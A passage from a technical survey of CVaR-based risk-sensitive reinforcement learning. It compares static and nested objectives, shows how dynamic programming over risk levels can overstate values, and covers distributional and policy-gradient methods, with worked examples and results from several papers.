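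Moghimi and Ku give a formula for this rule when distributions are continuous. The level at a later step is the probability, judged from that step, that the whole episode's return will be at or below the original α-quantile. These levels average to the original α across the states the agent might reach. Bad news therefore raises the level and makes the agent less risk-averse, while good news lowers it. In their example, the starting measure mixes CVaR at levels 0.4 and 0.8. The levels rise to 0.5 and 0.87 in the worse of two possible next states and fall to 0.25 and 0.7 in the better one.

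A risk manager may dislike this pattern, since she watches for traders who take more risk when they are behind. A defender of the first plan can reply that the riskier action was part of that plan and improved the tail of the outcome distribution, as evaluated at the start.

The formula for changing the risk level doesn't always keep the agent to its plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) applies the changing-level idea to the problem from the first section, in which an agent chooses twice and judges by the worst 10% of outcomes. When the agent reaches the critical state, its level rises from 0.1 to 1, which is the plain average. The planned risky action averages 0.7 there and the safe one 0, so the agent follows its plan. In the two-state example the formula also gives level 1 in s1, but the planned action there is the safe one, a2, and the agent would abandon it at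 that level. Any level below 0.6 would keep the agent to a2, and because a2 pays a sure amount, all of those levels reproduce its value equally well. Suitable levels therefore exist, but the designer can identify them only after finding the plan by other means.

### Three kinds of CVaR agent in a small world

Gagne and Dayan, who study human and animal decisions, compared precommitted CVaR, nested CVaR and what they call fixed CVaR. A fixed agent applies the same CVaR level to the full distribution of remaining returns in every state, so it is close to the naive agent.

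Their simulated agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and can move left or right. Leaving on the right, the goal, pays 3. Leaving on the left amounts to giving up and costs 2. Any move may go wrong and push the agent down a row, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Moves to the right go wrong twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18 the three behave as follows:

- The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every cell, even in the bottom row, where one more slip costs 15. Had it *started* in the bottom row at the same level, it would have gone left.
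- The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back if a slip takes it to the second or third row.
- The nested agent gives up at once and accepts the loss of 2.

The precommitted agent would seem reckless to someone who saw only the bottom row, and the nested agent timid if only the first move were visible. These differences appear only at intermediate levels of α. At lower and higher levels, the three agents behave more alike, either giving up from the start or heading for the goal throughout.

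The same kind of nested measure that made the agent gamble in the two-state example can also make it extremely cautious, as a variation on their two-choice problem shows. At α = 0.1, the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a path on which a loss of 5 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The possible loss of 5 lowers the static CVaR by only about 0.005. Under nesting it counts in full, because at each of four steps the branch leading towards it makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes.

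Gagne and Dayan designed these illustrations to separate the three agents, so they don't show how often the three would differ in practice. They also computed the precommitted policy with a recursion over risk levels that Hau and colleagues later showed can miss the best plan, so the policy in the grid may not be exactly optimal.

Gagne and Dayan also analysed data from an existing experiment in which 792 participants each made 200 pairs of linked choices. A model with CVaR fitted 40.2% of participants better than one based on averages, and many of these had an estimated α below 0.2. But the three kinds of agent fitted equally well because the task was too simple to separate them, so the results provide no evidence on whether people stand by their first evaluation. To test this, Gagne and Dayan suggest letting participants buy insurance at the outset against being knocked off course, then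 comparing how much they pay with what they later choose. This is similar to the offer to remove a1, but made to people.

### Static and nested hedgers side by side

In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin train both kinds of agent on one realistic task. The agent sells a one-year call option on a basket of four American bank stocks, which obliges it to pay the buyer whatever the basket is worth above $100 at the end of the year. To offset that risk, it trades the four stocks on each of 252 days, paying 0.1% on every trade. The simulated prices follow a model fitted to ten years of market data.

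Zhang and Godin trained one static agent and six nested ones at each of four risk levels. The nested agents learned to estimate their risk by minimising a score, as in the method of Coache and colleagues, and differed only in which score they used. The table gives the static CVaR of each agent's final profit in dollars, measured over 10,000 test paths at the risk level the agent trained on.

| Risk level α | Static agent | Six nested agents, worst to best |
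|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | −3.76 | −4.58 to −4.31 |
| 0.05 | −4.16 | −5.37 to −4.84 |
| 0.025 | −4.81 | −6.90 to −6.30 |
| 0.01 | −9.42 | −11.05 to −8.77 |

At the first three levels, the static agent beats all six nested agents on the measure it was meant to maximise. At α = 0.05 it also earns more on average, 0.22 against about −1.1, but its results vary more, with a standard deviation of 2.64 against 1.71 to 1.94. Zhang and Godin explain that the static agent holds more stock and uses the extra return that stocks tend to earn as a buffer against a shortfall at the end. The nested agents forgo that buffer because holding more stock adds risk before the end.

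At α = 0.01, four of the six nested agents score better than the static agent on the static CVaR it was trained to optimise. This looks like a training failure rather than evidence for nesting, because the static agents trained at the three milder levels score between −5.36 and −5.26 on CVaR at 0.01, far better than the −9.42 of the agent trained for it. Zhang and Godin suspect that training produced too few extreme losses for the agent to learn from.

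They then tested the agents on options with less time to run. This amounts to judging each policy from a later starting point, still by static CVaR at 0.05. For the static agent and the nested agent with a logarithmic score, both trained at that level, the results are:

| Months to expiry | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | −4.16 | −4.16 | −4.22 | −4.35 | −4.60 | −4.63 |
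| Nested | −4.89 | −4.34 | −3.94 | −3.64 | −3.58 | −3.58 |

With six months or less to run, all six nested agents trained at α = 0.05 are ahead. Zhang and Godin take this as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives. A defender of precommitment can accept these results and still reject the conclusion, because they support it only if the later evaluation counts. The study also doesn't include a static agent trained for two-month options, which would be a fairer comparison.

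The design also handicaps the static agent by leaving its cash out of its inputs. Zhang and Godin omit cash because adding a known amount to every outcome doesn't change the ranking under CVaR. That is right for the nested agents, but a static agent generally needs its running total, for the reasons Bäuerle and Ott gave. This one had to infer what it could from prices, holdings and the date, and it still won at three levels. However, each result comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed, so we don't know how much a static agent's score would change if it were trained again.

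It is harder to tell how well the nested agents did on the *nested* objective, because the study gives no nested value for the static agents. It does estimate how much money a seller would need to bring the measured risk to zero. At α = 0.05, a seller using the static agent needs about $16 for an option whose model price is $12. For the nested agent with the logarithmic score, the estimate is $137, and a slower check by nested simulation gives $150. For another nested agent, the estimate is $108 and the check gives $154, so the estimate was about 30% too low.

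The basket costs $100, and a seller who bought and held it could cover the option at any final price, apart from interest and trading fees. A requirement of $137 or $150 therefore points to a poor policy, a poor estimate, or a measure that gives enormous weight to fees on extreme price paths. A trader would not want to quote either figure in any of these cases. This weakens the pricing defence of nested CVaR, at least when an agent applies it daily for a year at this level.

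### What the designer has to decide

Experiments like these can measure how much each choice loses by the other's standard. At α = 0.05, the nested policies' static CVaR over the full year was between $0.68 and $1.21 per option worse than the static policy's. When re-evaluated with two months left, the static policy was about $1 worse than the nested ones. Better training could change both figures, but it could not settle which of them matters.

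Whether the first plan or the later evaluation should count depends on how the agent will be used. If the bank will hold every option to expiry and answers for its annual results, nobody will make the judgement that the two-month figure describes. If it may sell its positions or hand them to another desk in any month, somebody will make that judgement with real money at stake, and the annual figure alone is incomplete. The hospital and its patient differ on the same question.

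A designer who is unsure which evaluation should count can apply the offer from the two-state example to her own problem, assuming that the agent will take whatever looks best when it reaches s1. If she would pay to have a1 removed beforehand, she is giving priority to the first evaluation, and she should train a static agent and make sure that nothing re-plans without the threshold. If she would pay to keep a1, static CVaR at that level is not her objective. That answer alone doesn't show that her objective is nested CVaR, because a designer who cared only about the average would also pay up to 20 to keep a1.

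## Whether dynamic programming over risk levels finds the static optimum

A designer who gives priority to the first evaluation needs an algorithm that maximises static CVaR. Tracking the running reward achieves this, but the grid of thresholds can be very large. From 2015, many researchers instead tracked the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Published papers claimed to prove that this method finds the best policy. In 2023, Hau and colleagues used the two-state example to show that the method can solve a different problem, even when implemented correctly.

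### Splitting CVaR by the next state

The method starts from a correct formula that Pflug and Pichler circulated in 2012 and published in 2016. This formula follows from the reweighting formula for CVaR, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of any complete episode by at most 1/α.

The adversary can make its changes in two stages. It first gives each next state s a new probability w_s in place of the true one, p_s, and then divides w_s among the episodes that pass through s. The first stage has already multiplied those episodes by w_s/p_s, so the second can multiply each of them by at most p_s/(αw_s). That is the limit that defines CVaR at level αw_s/p_s. Therefore

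CVaR_α[X] = min over w of Σ w_s · CVaR_{αw_s/p_s}[X | s],

where the w_s sum to 1 and none exceeds p_s/α. CVaR today is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs tomorrow, at changed risk levels. Weighted by the true probabilities, the new levels average to α.

In the two-state example, plan a1 has a CVaR of −7.14 at α = 0.7. No weighted average of its later CVaRs at that same level, 14.3 in s1 and 10 in s2, could equal −7.14. The formula gives the correct value by changing the level in each state. The adversary gives s1 a probability of 2/7, which sets its level to 0.4, where the gamble has a CVaR of −50. It gives s2 a probability of 5/7, which sets its level to 1, where the CVaR is 10. The weighted average is then (2/7) × (−50) + (5/7) × 10 = −7.14.

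### Value iteration over risk levels

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this formula into a planning algorithm by adding a choice of action. They counted costs. For rewards, with y for the current risk level, their equation is

V(s, y) = max over a of min over w of Σ w(s′) [ r + γV(s′, y·w(s′)/p(s′ | s, a)) ],

with the same limits on w as before, at level y. The agent starts at y = α. After each move, it multiplies y by w(s′)/p(s′ | s, a) for the state it has reached, using the adversary's worst choice of w, and then looks up the action for its new pair (s, y).

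Chow and colleagues prove that static CVaR equals the worst average return an adversary can cause when the product of its probability multipliers along any path is at most 1/α. The quantity 1/y is the adversary's remaining budget, so making one bad event much more likely leaves less budget for later ones. Under nested CVaR, the adversary gets a fresh budget at every step.

The algorithm has several practical advantages. The added number is bounded whatever the size of the rewards, and each update is a contraction with factor γ. Because y·CVaR_y is piecewise linear in y for any discrete distribution, y·V(s, y) is well suited to linear interpolation between grid points, which makes the adversary's problem a linear program. One run fills in a table for every starting state and risk level. Chow and colleagues state that the solution equals the best static CVaR, that the actions in the table form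 an optimal policy, and that the interpolation error vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

They tested the algorithm on a map of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, using 21 risk levels, and planning took about two hours. They then moved obstacles at random to imitate errors in the map and ran each policy 400 times. The risk-neutral policy hit an obstacle in more than 120 runs, and the policy for α = 0.11 hit one in 5. Average cost on successful runs was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the other. These results are good evidence that the α = 0.11 policy is cautious and robust, but they are no evidence that it is optimal, because the experiment compares it with a risk-neutral policy and not with the best static CVaR policy.

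Others built on the result. According to Hau and colleagues, Stanko and Macek proposed a faster version, Rigter and co-authors extended it without proof to agents that are uncertain about the model, Ding and Feinberg made their own optimality claims, and Jin and co-authors applied it to the motion of automated vehicles. Chapman and co-authors had hinted at a problem in papers from 2019 and 2022.

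### Who chooses first

Pflug and Pichler's formula applies to one fixed policy. Finding the best policy requires the maximum over policies of the minimum over w, so the agent commits to an action in s1 before the adversary chooses w. The recursion instead takes the minimum over w of the maximum over actions, so the adversary commits to w first and the agent picks its best action for that w.

The agent never does worse by choosing second, so the recursion's value is never too low, but it can be too high. In their proof, Chow and colleagues treat the two orders as equal when one line of the induction step moves the choice of later policies outside the choice of reweighting, and they don't justify the move. The two orders give the same value if the problem has a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side could gain by changing only its own, but Hau and colleagues show that a saddle point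 may not exist.

They use the two-state example at α = 0.5, where the probability the adversary assigns to s1 equals the risk level in s1. The table lists the value at the start for several choices.

| New probability of s1 | With a1 in s1 | With a2 in s1 | With the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

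If the agent commits first, the adversary responds to a1 by choosing 0.4, which gives a value of −14, and to a2 by choosing 1, which gives a value of 0. The best static CVaR is therefore 0. The recursion instead takes the minimum of the last column, which is 4. No policy can achieve this value, because the agent would have to play a2 if the adversary chose 0.4 and a1 if the adversary chose 1, whereas a real agent plays the same action in s1 whatever the adversary chooses.

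Both actions score 0 in s1 at level 0.6, so they tie at the recursion's solution. A program that breaks the tie by choosing a1 returns a policy with a CVaR of −14 but reports its value as 4.

The same calculation shows that the error extends beyond α = 0.5. For every α between 0.3 and 0.8, the recursion gives 10 − 3/α, which is too high. At the level of 0.7 used in earlier sections, it gives 5.71, whereas the best plan scores 2.86. Below 0.3 and above 0.8 the recursion is exact, because one action is better at every level the adversary could impose on s1, so the order of choice makes no difference.

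### Finer grids and coin tosses

The value of 4 is the exact solution of the recursion with a continuous risk level. With a grid of three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), interpolation raises the reported value to 5. Refining the grid lowers it to 4 but no further. Interpolation overstates the recursion's value, and the recursion overstates the best CVaR. The convergence theorem of Chow and colleagues bounds the interpolation error but not the error from the recursion itself.

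Randomising the action in s1 need not achieve the recursion's value, even though in many two-player games the order of choice stops mattering once players can randomise. Suppose that the agent plays a1 in s1 with probability 0.1. The CVaR of this plan is −1.4, although averaging the two action columns in the table with weights 0.1 and 0.9 gives at least 4, the recursion's value, whatever the adversary does. The CVaR is lower because the adversary reweights complete episodes, including the result of the randomisation, so it can raise the probability of exactly those episodes in which the agent gambled and lost.

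### A case where the best action never wins

In the two-state example, a lucky tie-break would still give the right action. An example in the appendix to Hau and colleagues rules this out. The agent starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability. State s2 pays 200, and in s1 the agent has three actions. Action a2 pays 0, and a3 pays −100 or 400 with equal probability. The values Hau and colleagues report for a1 fit a loss of 600 with probability 0.25 and a gain of 600 otherwise.

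| Action in s1 | True CVaR at the start, α = 0.5 | Score in s1 at the recursion's level, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 50 | −100 |

The recursion reports 100 and returns a1 or a2, so the agent gets 0 when it could have had 50. Action a3 is the only optimal action for every α between 0.375 and 0.6875, but the recursion does not select it at any α. Action a3 does reasonably well against every reweighting, but for each particular reweighting some other action does at least as well, so an agent that chooses after seeing the reweighting never needs a3.

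Hau and colleagues show that increasing the stakes under a1 can make the loss from following the recursion arbitrarily large. By also changing the probability of s2, they produce failures at any α strictly between 0 and 1. Their examples have a single decision, so the recursion can fail without long episodes or dependence on history. Hau and colleagues don't show how often it fails in practical problems.

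### Why evaluating a fixed policy still works

If a policy takes the same action in s1 under every reweighting, the recursion contains no maximum to swap with the minimum. It then reduces to Pflug and Pichler's formula, and the minimum of each action column in the first table is correct, −14 for a1 and 0 for a2. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the recursion passes any test that evaluates a fixed policy.

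The equivalent recursion for EVaR, the entropic measure with a risk level, fails even that test. Ni and Lai proposed it in 2022, with the same rule for changing levels as for CVaR. The rule sets tomorrow's level at αw_s/p_s, and a level can't exceed 1, so the adversary can't multiply any probability by more than 1/α. EVaR itself allows larger multiples, because it limits the total relative entropy, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the true one, to −log α.

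Hau and colleagues give an example with no decisions and α = 0.75, in which two equally likely states have rewards of 1 and 0. The cap stops the adversary from raising the probability of the zero reward above 2/3, so the recursion gives an EVaR of 0.33. Without the cap, the adversary can raise that probability to about 0.86, and the true EVaR is 0.14. A corrected formula lets the adversary choose the new probabilities and the new levels separately, within one overall entropy budget. It is exact for a fixed policy but fails when used to choose a policy, for the same reason as the CVaR recursion.

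### Why the quantile version succeeds

VaR also has a risk-level decomposition, and here the algorithm does find the best policy:

VaR_α[X] = sup over w of min over s of VaR_{αw_s/p_s}[X | s]

The levels have a different role for a quantile objective, which is the highest return that all episodes reach once the worst fraction α is excluded. The weights w determine how many of the excluded episodes come from each state. The formula maximises over w to find the most favourable division, and this maximisation can be swapped with the one over policies. The formula also takes a minimum over states, but this causes no error because the action in one state affects only that state's term.

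In the two-state example at α = 0.3, the designer can disregard the worst 30% of episodes. Under plan a1, the losing gambles in s1 make up 20% of episodes, and every other episode returns at least 10. Under plan a2, half of all episodes return 0, which exceeds the 30% limit. The recursion allows a risk level of 0.4 in s1, selects a1 and computes a value of 10, which is correct.

Hau and colleagues extend the result to longer episodes, where the optimal policy can be deterministic but has to keep track of the risk level at each step. They also correct an earlier quantile algorithm by Li, Zhong and Brandeau. A quantile can have more than one value. For example, when a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li, Zhong and Brandeau defined their objective as the lowest such value, but their recursion computed the highest. VaR still ignores the size of extreme losses, so it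 is not a substitute for CVaR.

### A policy that changes with its own evaluation

The refutation left it unclear how the recursion can report the wrong value for the policy it outputs, even though it evaluates fixed policies correctly. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain this by studying evaluation instead of optimisation. The output is a risk-dependent policy, a table with an action for each pair of state and risk level. When the adversary changes the reweighting inside the recursion, the risk level changes and the action can change with it, so the adversary no longer faces one fixed course of behaviour.

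In the two-state example, the recursion's table can contain a2 in s1 up to level 0.6 and a1 above it. Starting at α = 0.5, the agent reaches s1 at level 0.6 and always takes a2 there. The episodes that reach s1 are the worst half, so a correct evaluation doubles the probability of s1, which puts s1 at level 1. But at level 1 the table contains a1, which averages 40, so the recursion uses the value of a1 instead of a2 and overestimates the return in the true worst case. It assigns a value of 4 to a policy whose CVaR is 0, an evaluation gap of 4.

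Godbout and Durand prove that such a gap is never negative. The product of any sequence of step-by-step reweightings is a permitted reweighting of complete episodes, so the recursion minimises over a subset of the adversary's options and can't return a value below the true minimum.

They also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a gap of zero. For at least one worst-case reweighting of complete episodes under the policy's actual behaviour, it must be possible to assign a risk level to every point of every episode so that three constraints hold. First, the levels start at α and end at α times the factor by which the reweighting multiplies that episode. Second, at each step, the levels of the possible next states average to the current level under the true probabilities. Third, at each assigned level, the table contains the action that the agent actually took. In the case above, the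 first two constraints put s1 at level 1, but the third requires a level no higher than 0.6.

If the action depends only on the state, the constraint on actions holds at any level, so there is no gap between the reported value and the true CVaR. Some policies that depend on the level also have no gap. In the three-action example at α = 0.5, Godbout and Durand examine a table that takes a3 in s1 at levels of 0.5 and above, and a2 at lower levels. This policy is optimal, and the recursion correctly reports its CVaR as 50. The algorithm still doesn't select it, because it maximises the reported value, and a table that alternates between a2 and a1 has an inflated reported value of 100.

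Their results assume finite numbers of states and actions, a fixed horizon and deterministic policies. A counterexample is just as valid under these restrictions, but the exact condition for a zero gap has been proved only under them.

### One table for every risk level

The 2015 method was appealing largely because one table would give the best policy for every starting level. Godbout and Durand prove that no algorithm can always produce a risk-dependent policy that does this. In the three-action example, the best action in s1 is a2 for a starting level of α = 0.25, a3 for α = 0.5 and a1 for α = 0.75. They compute that a correct evaluation of each best policy assigns s1 a level of 0.5 in all three cases, so a table that stores one action for s1 at that level cannot be optimal for all three starting levels.

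This argument relies on the level a correct evaluation would assign, but a policy with an evaluation gap can take the right action at a wrong level. The two-state example avoids that complication, at least for the recursion's own table. For every α between 0.3 and 0.8, the recursion sends the agent to level 0.6 in s1, where a1 and a2 tie. The best plan is a2 up to α = 7/9 and a1 above it. The agent is therefore wrong between 7/9 and 0.8 if the table contains a2 at level 0.6, and from 0.3 up to 7/9 if it contains a1.

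Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters, as they say running-reward methods do. But a single backward pass of a running-reward method already covers every risk level. Choosing a single starting level is also not enough to correct the recursion, which fails in the two-state example even when α = 0.5 is the only starting level considered.

### What stays usable

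None of this affects running-reward methods, which swap only maximisations. Pflug and Pichler's formula also remains valid, and a designer can use it to evaluate any policy whose actions are fixed before the adversary chooses the reweighting. This includes a policy from the flawed recursion, once the designer fixes the action it takes after each history so that the action no longer varies with the reweighting.

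The recursion's value is still useful as an upper bound. With a known model and the interpolation described above, no policy can have a higher static CVaR than this value. A designer can therefore compare it with the CVaR of the returned policy, calculated exactly or estimated by simulation. At α = 0.9 in the two-state example, the recursion's value is 16.7 and it returns a1, whose CVaR is also 16.7, so a1 must be optimal. At α = 0.5 the recursion's value is 4, and a2 has a CVaR of 0. Action a2 is optimal there, but the comparison can't prove it, because a positive gap may mean a poor policy, a loose bound, or both. The bound also holds only if the recursion is solved accurately, and a neural network trained on samples may give a value below the true optimum.

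Hau and colleagues thank Chow for comments that inspired their paper, so he seems to have had a part in the correction. An exact algorithm over risk levels for a single starting α would still be useful, because its grid would not need adjusting to the size of the rewards. Godbout and Durand leave that as future work, along with two questions it may depend on. One is whether every policy has some risk-dependent version without a gap at a given starting level. The other is whether a program can detect a gap without first computing the policy's static CVaR by other means.

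## Whether distributional and policy-gradient learning reach the static objective

Grids of thresholds and tables of risk levels don't suit large problems in which a neural network has to learn from sampled episodes, so most designers who want static CVaR adapt one of two standard kinds of deep reinforcement learning. Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of returns and calculate CVaR from it. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, in small steps that should raise CVaR. Both can miss the static optimum, and more data corrects only some of these failures.

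### Picking the action with the best CVaR from here on

A distributional learner stores a distribution of future returns for each state and action, often as a list of quantiles. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. The learner then

1. computes the CVaR, at level α, of the stored distribution for each action in s′;
2. picks the action with the highest CVaR;
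3. multiplies that action's stored returns by γ and adds r;
4. moves the stored distribution for (s, a) a little towards the result.

A distributional learner needs only one observed successor per update, because the return distribution in a state is a mixture of the distributions that can follow it. It therefore avoids the optimistic bias that nested methods have when they estimate one-step CVaR from small batches.

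In the two-state example at α = 0.7, this greedy rule chooses the gamble in s1 because 14.3 exceeds 0. It then passes the gamble's full distribution back to the start, where it correctly computes a CVaR of −7.14. The evaluation gap is zero, but the plan is still wrong. The rule behaves like the sophisticated planner described earlier.

Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) proves that the greedy rule can miss both the static and the nested optimum. It uses two small problems, which are easiest to follow with α = 0.4 and fair coins.

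In one problem, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.01 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if a first fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, a second fair coin is tossed, and the gamble pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The gamble therefore returns 0 with probability 0.25, and its CVaR at level 0.4 is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 1)/0.4 = 0.375. An agent following the greedy rule takes the gamble, which is optimal under the static objective. Under the nested objective, the second toss is worth 0, because more than 40% of its outcomes are 0. The worst 40% of outcomes at the first toss are then all tails, so the gamble is worth 0 and the sure 0.01 is optimal.

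In the other problem, the first toss is compulsory, and after tails the agent chooses between a second toss and a sure 0.01. The greedy rule takes the sure amount because the toss has a CVaR of 0 from that state. Half of all episodes then return 0.01, and the CVaR at the start is 0.01. Tossing again would have given a starting CVaR of 0.375. The greedy rule therefore does not find the best static policy, even though that policy needs only one fixed action and no memory.

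The greedy rule thus misses the nested optimum in one problem and the static optimum in the other. Even when an agent trained this way has exact distributions, its designer cannot tell in advance which objective it will optimise, if any.

### Carrying a threshold through the episode

Lim and Malik's repair changes how the learner picks the next action. The agent chooses its first action by CVaR and sets a threshold z equal to the α-quantile of that action's distribution. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (z − r)/γ, as in the running-reward methods, and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new threshold. The learning rule chooses the action in step 2 the same way. The method still stores only one distribution per state and action, whereas a full running-reward method stores a separate one for each threshold as well.

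If the learner in the compulsory-toss problem has the correct distribution for tossing again, the 0.4-quantile at the start is 1. After tails, the expected shortfall is 0.5 for the second toss and 0.99 for the sure amount, so the agent tosses again.

If the learner instead starts from the distribution that the greedy rule produced, the 0.4-quantile is 0.01. Against that threshold, the sure amount has no shortfall and the toss has a shortfall of 0.005, so the agent takes the sure amount and the threshold stays at 0.01. The learner therefore keeps the wrong plan, as happened when Moghimi and Ku's method alternated between policies and thresholds.

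Lim and Malik's guarantee is consistent with this. If the best static policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and the learner uses suitable thresholds, the new update leaves the optimal action's distribution unchanged. They leave open whether learning reaches that distribution from another starting point. If the best policy also depends on the rewards the agent has already collected, one distribution per state and action is generally not enough to represent it.

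In their experiments, the repair did better than the greedy rule. In one task, the agent chooses three times between a volatile reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a steady one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). They calculate that the best fixed policy takes the volatile reward every time once α exceeds about 0.63. If the last choice is judged alone, however, the volatile reward is better only above about 0.83. Between these values, an agent following the greedy rule wrongly takes the steady reward at the last choice, because the rule doesn't account for independent rewards partly offsetting each other over an episode. The modified learner had a higher CVaR than the greedy one at every level tested.

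It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, although each policy was tested on only ten real price paths, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 on real prices is the average of just the two worst outcomes. On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the modified learner had the best CVaR overall, while the greedy rule did worse than a risk-neutral learner on both the mean and CVaR. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) left the method out of its comparison because a 2024 study had found that it did not work very well.

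### Differentiating CVaR directly

A policy-gradient method represents the policy as a network with parameters θ that gives each action a probability. It runs N episodes, estimates how small changes in θ would affect the objective, adjusts θ in the direction it estimates will improve the objective most, and repeats. Because the method scores complete episodes, it can use static CVaR as its objective without breaking it into steps.

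Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard estimator, which Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived in 2015. With Rᵢ for the return of episode i and q̂ for the α-quantile of the batch, it is

∇CVaR_α ≈ (1/(αN)) Σᵢ 1{Rᵢ ≤ q̂} · (Rᵢ − q̂) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

The last sum points in the direction that makes the actions of episode i more likely. The indicator 1{Rᵢ ≤ q̂} is 1 for episodes in the worst fraction α and 0 for the rest. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, only 20 episodes contribute. For these episodes, the factor Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, so the agent only learns to avoid what it did in its worst episodes and never directly reinforces what it did in good ones.

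In the two-state example, let x be the probability of gambling in s1. At α = 0.7 the static CVaR of the whole plan is

2.86 − 10x,

so following the exact gradient lowers x to zero from any starting point. The agent learns a2, which the greedy distributional rule misses.

The result is different at α = 0.8, where CVaR is 3.75 − 8.75x for x below 2/3 and 25x − 18.75 above it. Always gambling (x = 1) gives the highest CVaR, 6.25. But a network that starts by choosing evenly, at x = 0.5, follows the gradient to x = 0, where CVaR is 3.75. Each step improves the specified objective, but the final policy is not optimal for it.

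Convergence theorems for these methods allow for this outcome. In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) combine distributional and policy-gradient learning. Their algorithm computes the return distribution of the current policy by repeated updates, which converge because the policy is fixed and the updates involve no choice of action. They derive a formula for how this distribution changes with the policy parameters θ and use it to obtain the CVaR gradient. For a version that stores probabilities on a fixed grid of returns, they prove that the algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point in finite time, even if it evaluates the policy inexactly.

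A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero, including the lower peak in the example above. The theorem also covers only policies that depend on the current state. Yu and colleagues report that their algorithm found optimal policies in a simulated cliff-walking task with far fewer samples than the episode-based estimator.

### Blindness to success

Ignoring 95% of a batch wastes data and can stop learning altogether. Greenberg and colleagues show this in a simulated maze. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and gains 16 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a penalty that averages 32 points. The short path has the best average return, but the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

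During training with the standard estimator, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of those episodes fell in the worst 5%, so the optimiser never received them. Greenberg and colleagues named this "blindness to success", the problem that Moghimi and Ku later suspected in their lander experiment. In most batches, the agent spent all the worst episodes wandering without meeting the guard or reaching the goal, for a return of exactly −32. The quantile q̂ was then also −32, so Rᵢ − q̂ was zero for every episode the indicator selected, which made the whole gradient zero.

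This is not a sampling error. If 25% of episodes return −32, a small change in θ might lower that share to 24.9%, but the worst 5% still return −32 and CVaR doesn't move. The exact gradient is zero too. Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability that training escapes within n updates by

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²),

where β is the share of episodes tied at the lowest return. For α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million updates, the bound is below one in ten million. Larger batches make it smaller still, because escape depends on a batch having unusually few bad episodes.

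As a remedy, the program starts training at a risk level of 1, the plain average, and gradually lowers it to α, so that good episodes count early in training. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with a guard. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that sampling exactly from the worst fraction α would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by at least a factor of α.

In the maze, the agent took the short path when trained with the gradual schedule alone, and harder sampling alone left it blind to successful episodes. With both, it learned the long path. In a driving simulation at α = 0.01, the combination cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard estimator had a worse CVaR than a risk-neutral learner. The method needs some control over the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but often isn't in the real world.

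### Capping returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but replaces its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. Mead, Costen and colleagues prove that if C is the α-quantile of the return under the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR.

Since min(R, C) equals C − (C − R)₊, this is the shortfall problem of the running-reward methods with the threshold fixed at C. The program also splits the capped return into the same increments that Muni and colleagues use. A good episode now contributes, because raising a return from far below the cap to the cap counts as an improvement.

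Nobody knows the best policy's quantile in advance, so Mead and colleagues move the cap gradually towards the current policy's quantile and never let it fall below a chosen minimum. In the two-state example at α = 0.8, this method can stop at the lower peak, as Moghimi and Ku's alternation did. If the agent plays safe, the cap moves to 10, where playing safe looks best, and never reaches the correct value of 100. A minimum cap low enough to be safe doesn't prevent this.

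Each method was trained six times at α = 0.05 in a harder version of the guarded maze with a continuous map. CVaR-PPO applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, only to the worst episodes.

| Method | Reached the CVaR-optimal path | Settled on the short path | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
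| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a smaller maze, CVaR-PPO also reached the right path reliably but needed about twice as many steps. In a betting game where each bet wins with probability 0.8, training with the standard gradient produced a policy that bet almost nothing, while return capping found a better policy.

The results depend on the minimum cap in a way the theorem does not predict. In the betting and road-navigation tasks, setting the minimum to the optimal policy's true quantile worked best. In both mazes, that setting led the agent to the risk-neutral path, and the agent needed a much lower minimum. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap rewards the easy short path too early, before the agent has discovered the long one. In their lunar-landing task, they had to train a risk-neutral agent for 400,000 steps to find a minimum that worked.

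### Adding quantile gradients

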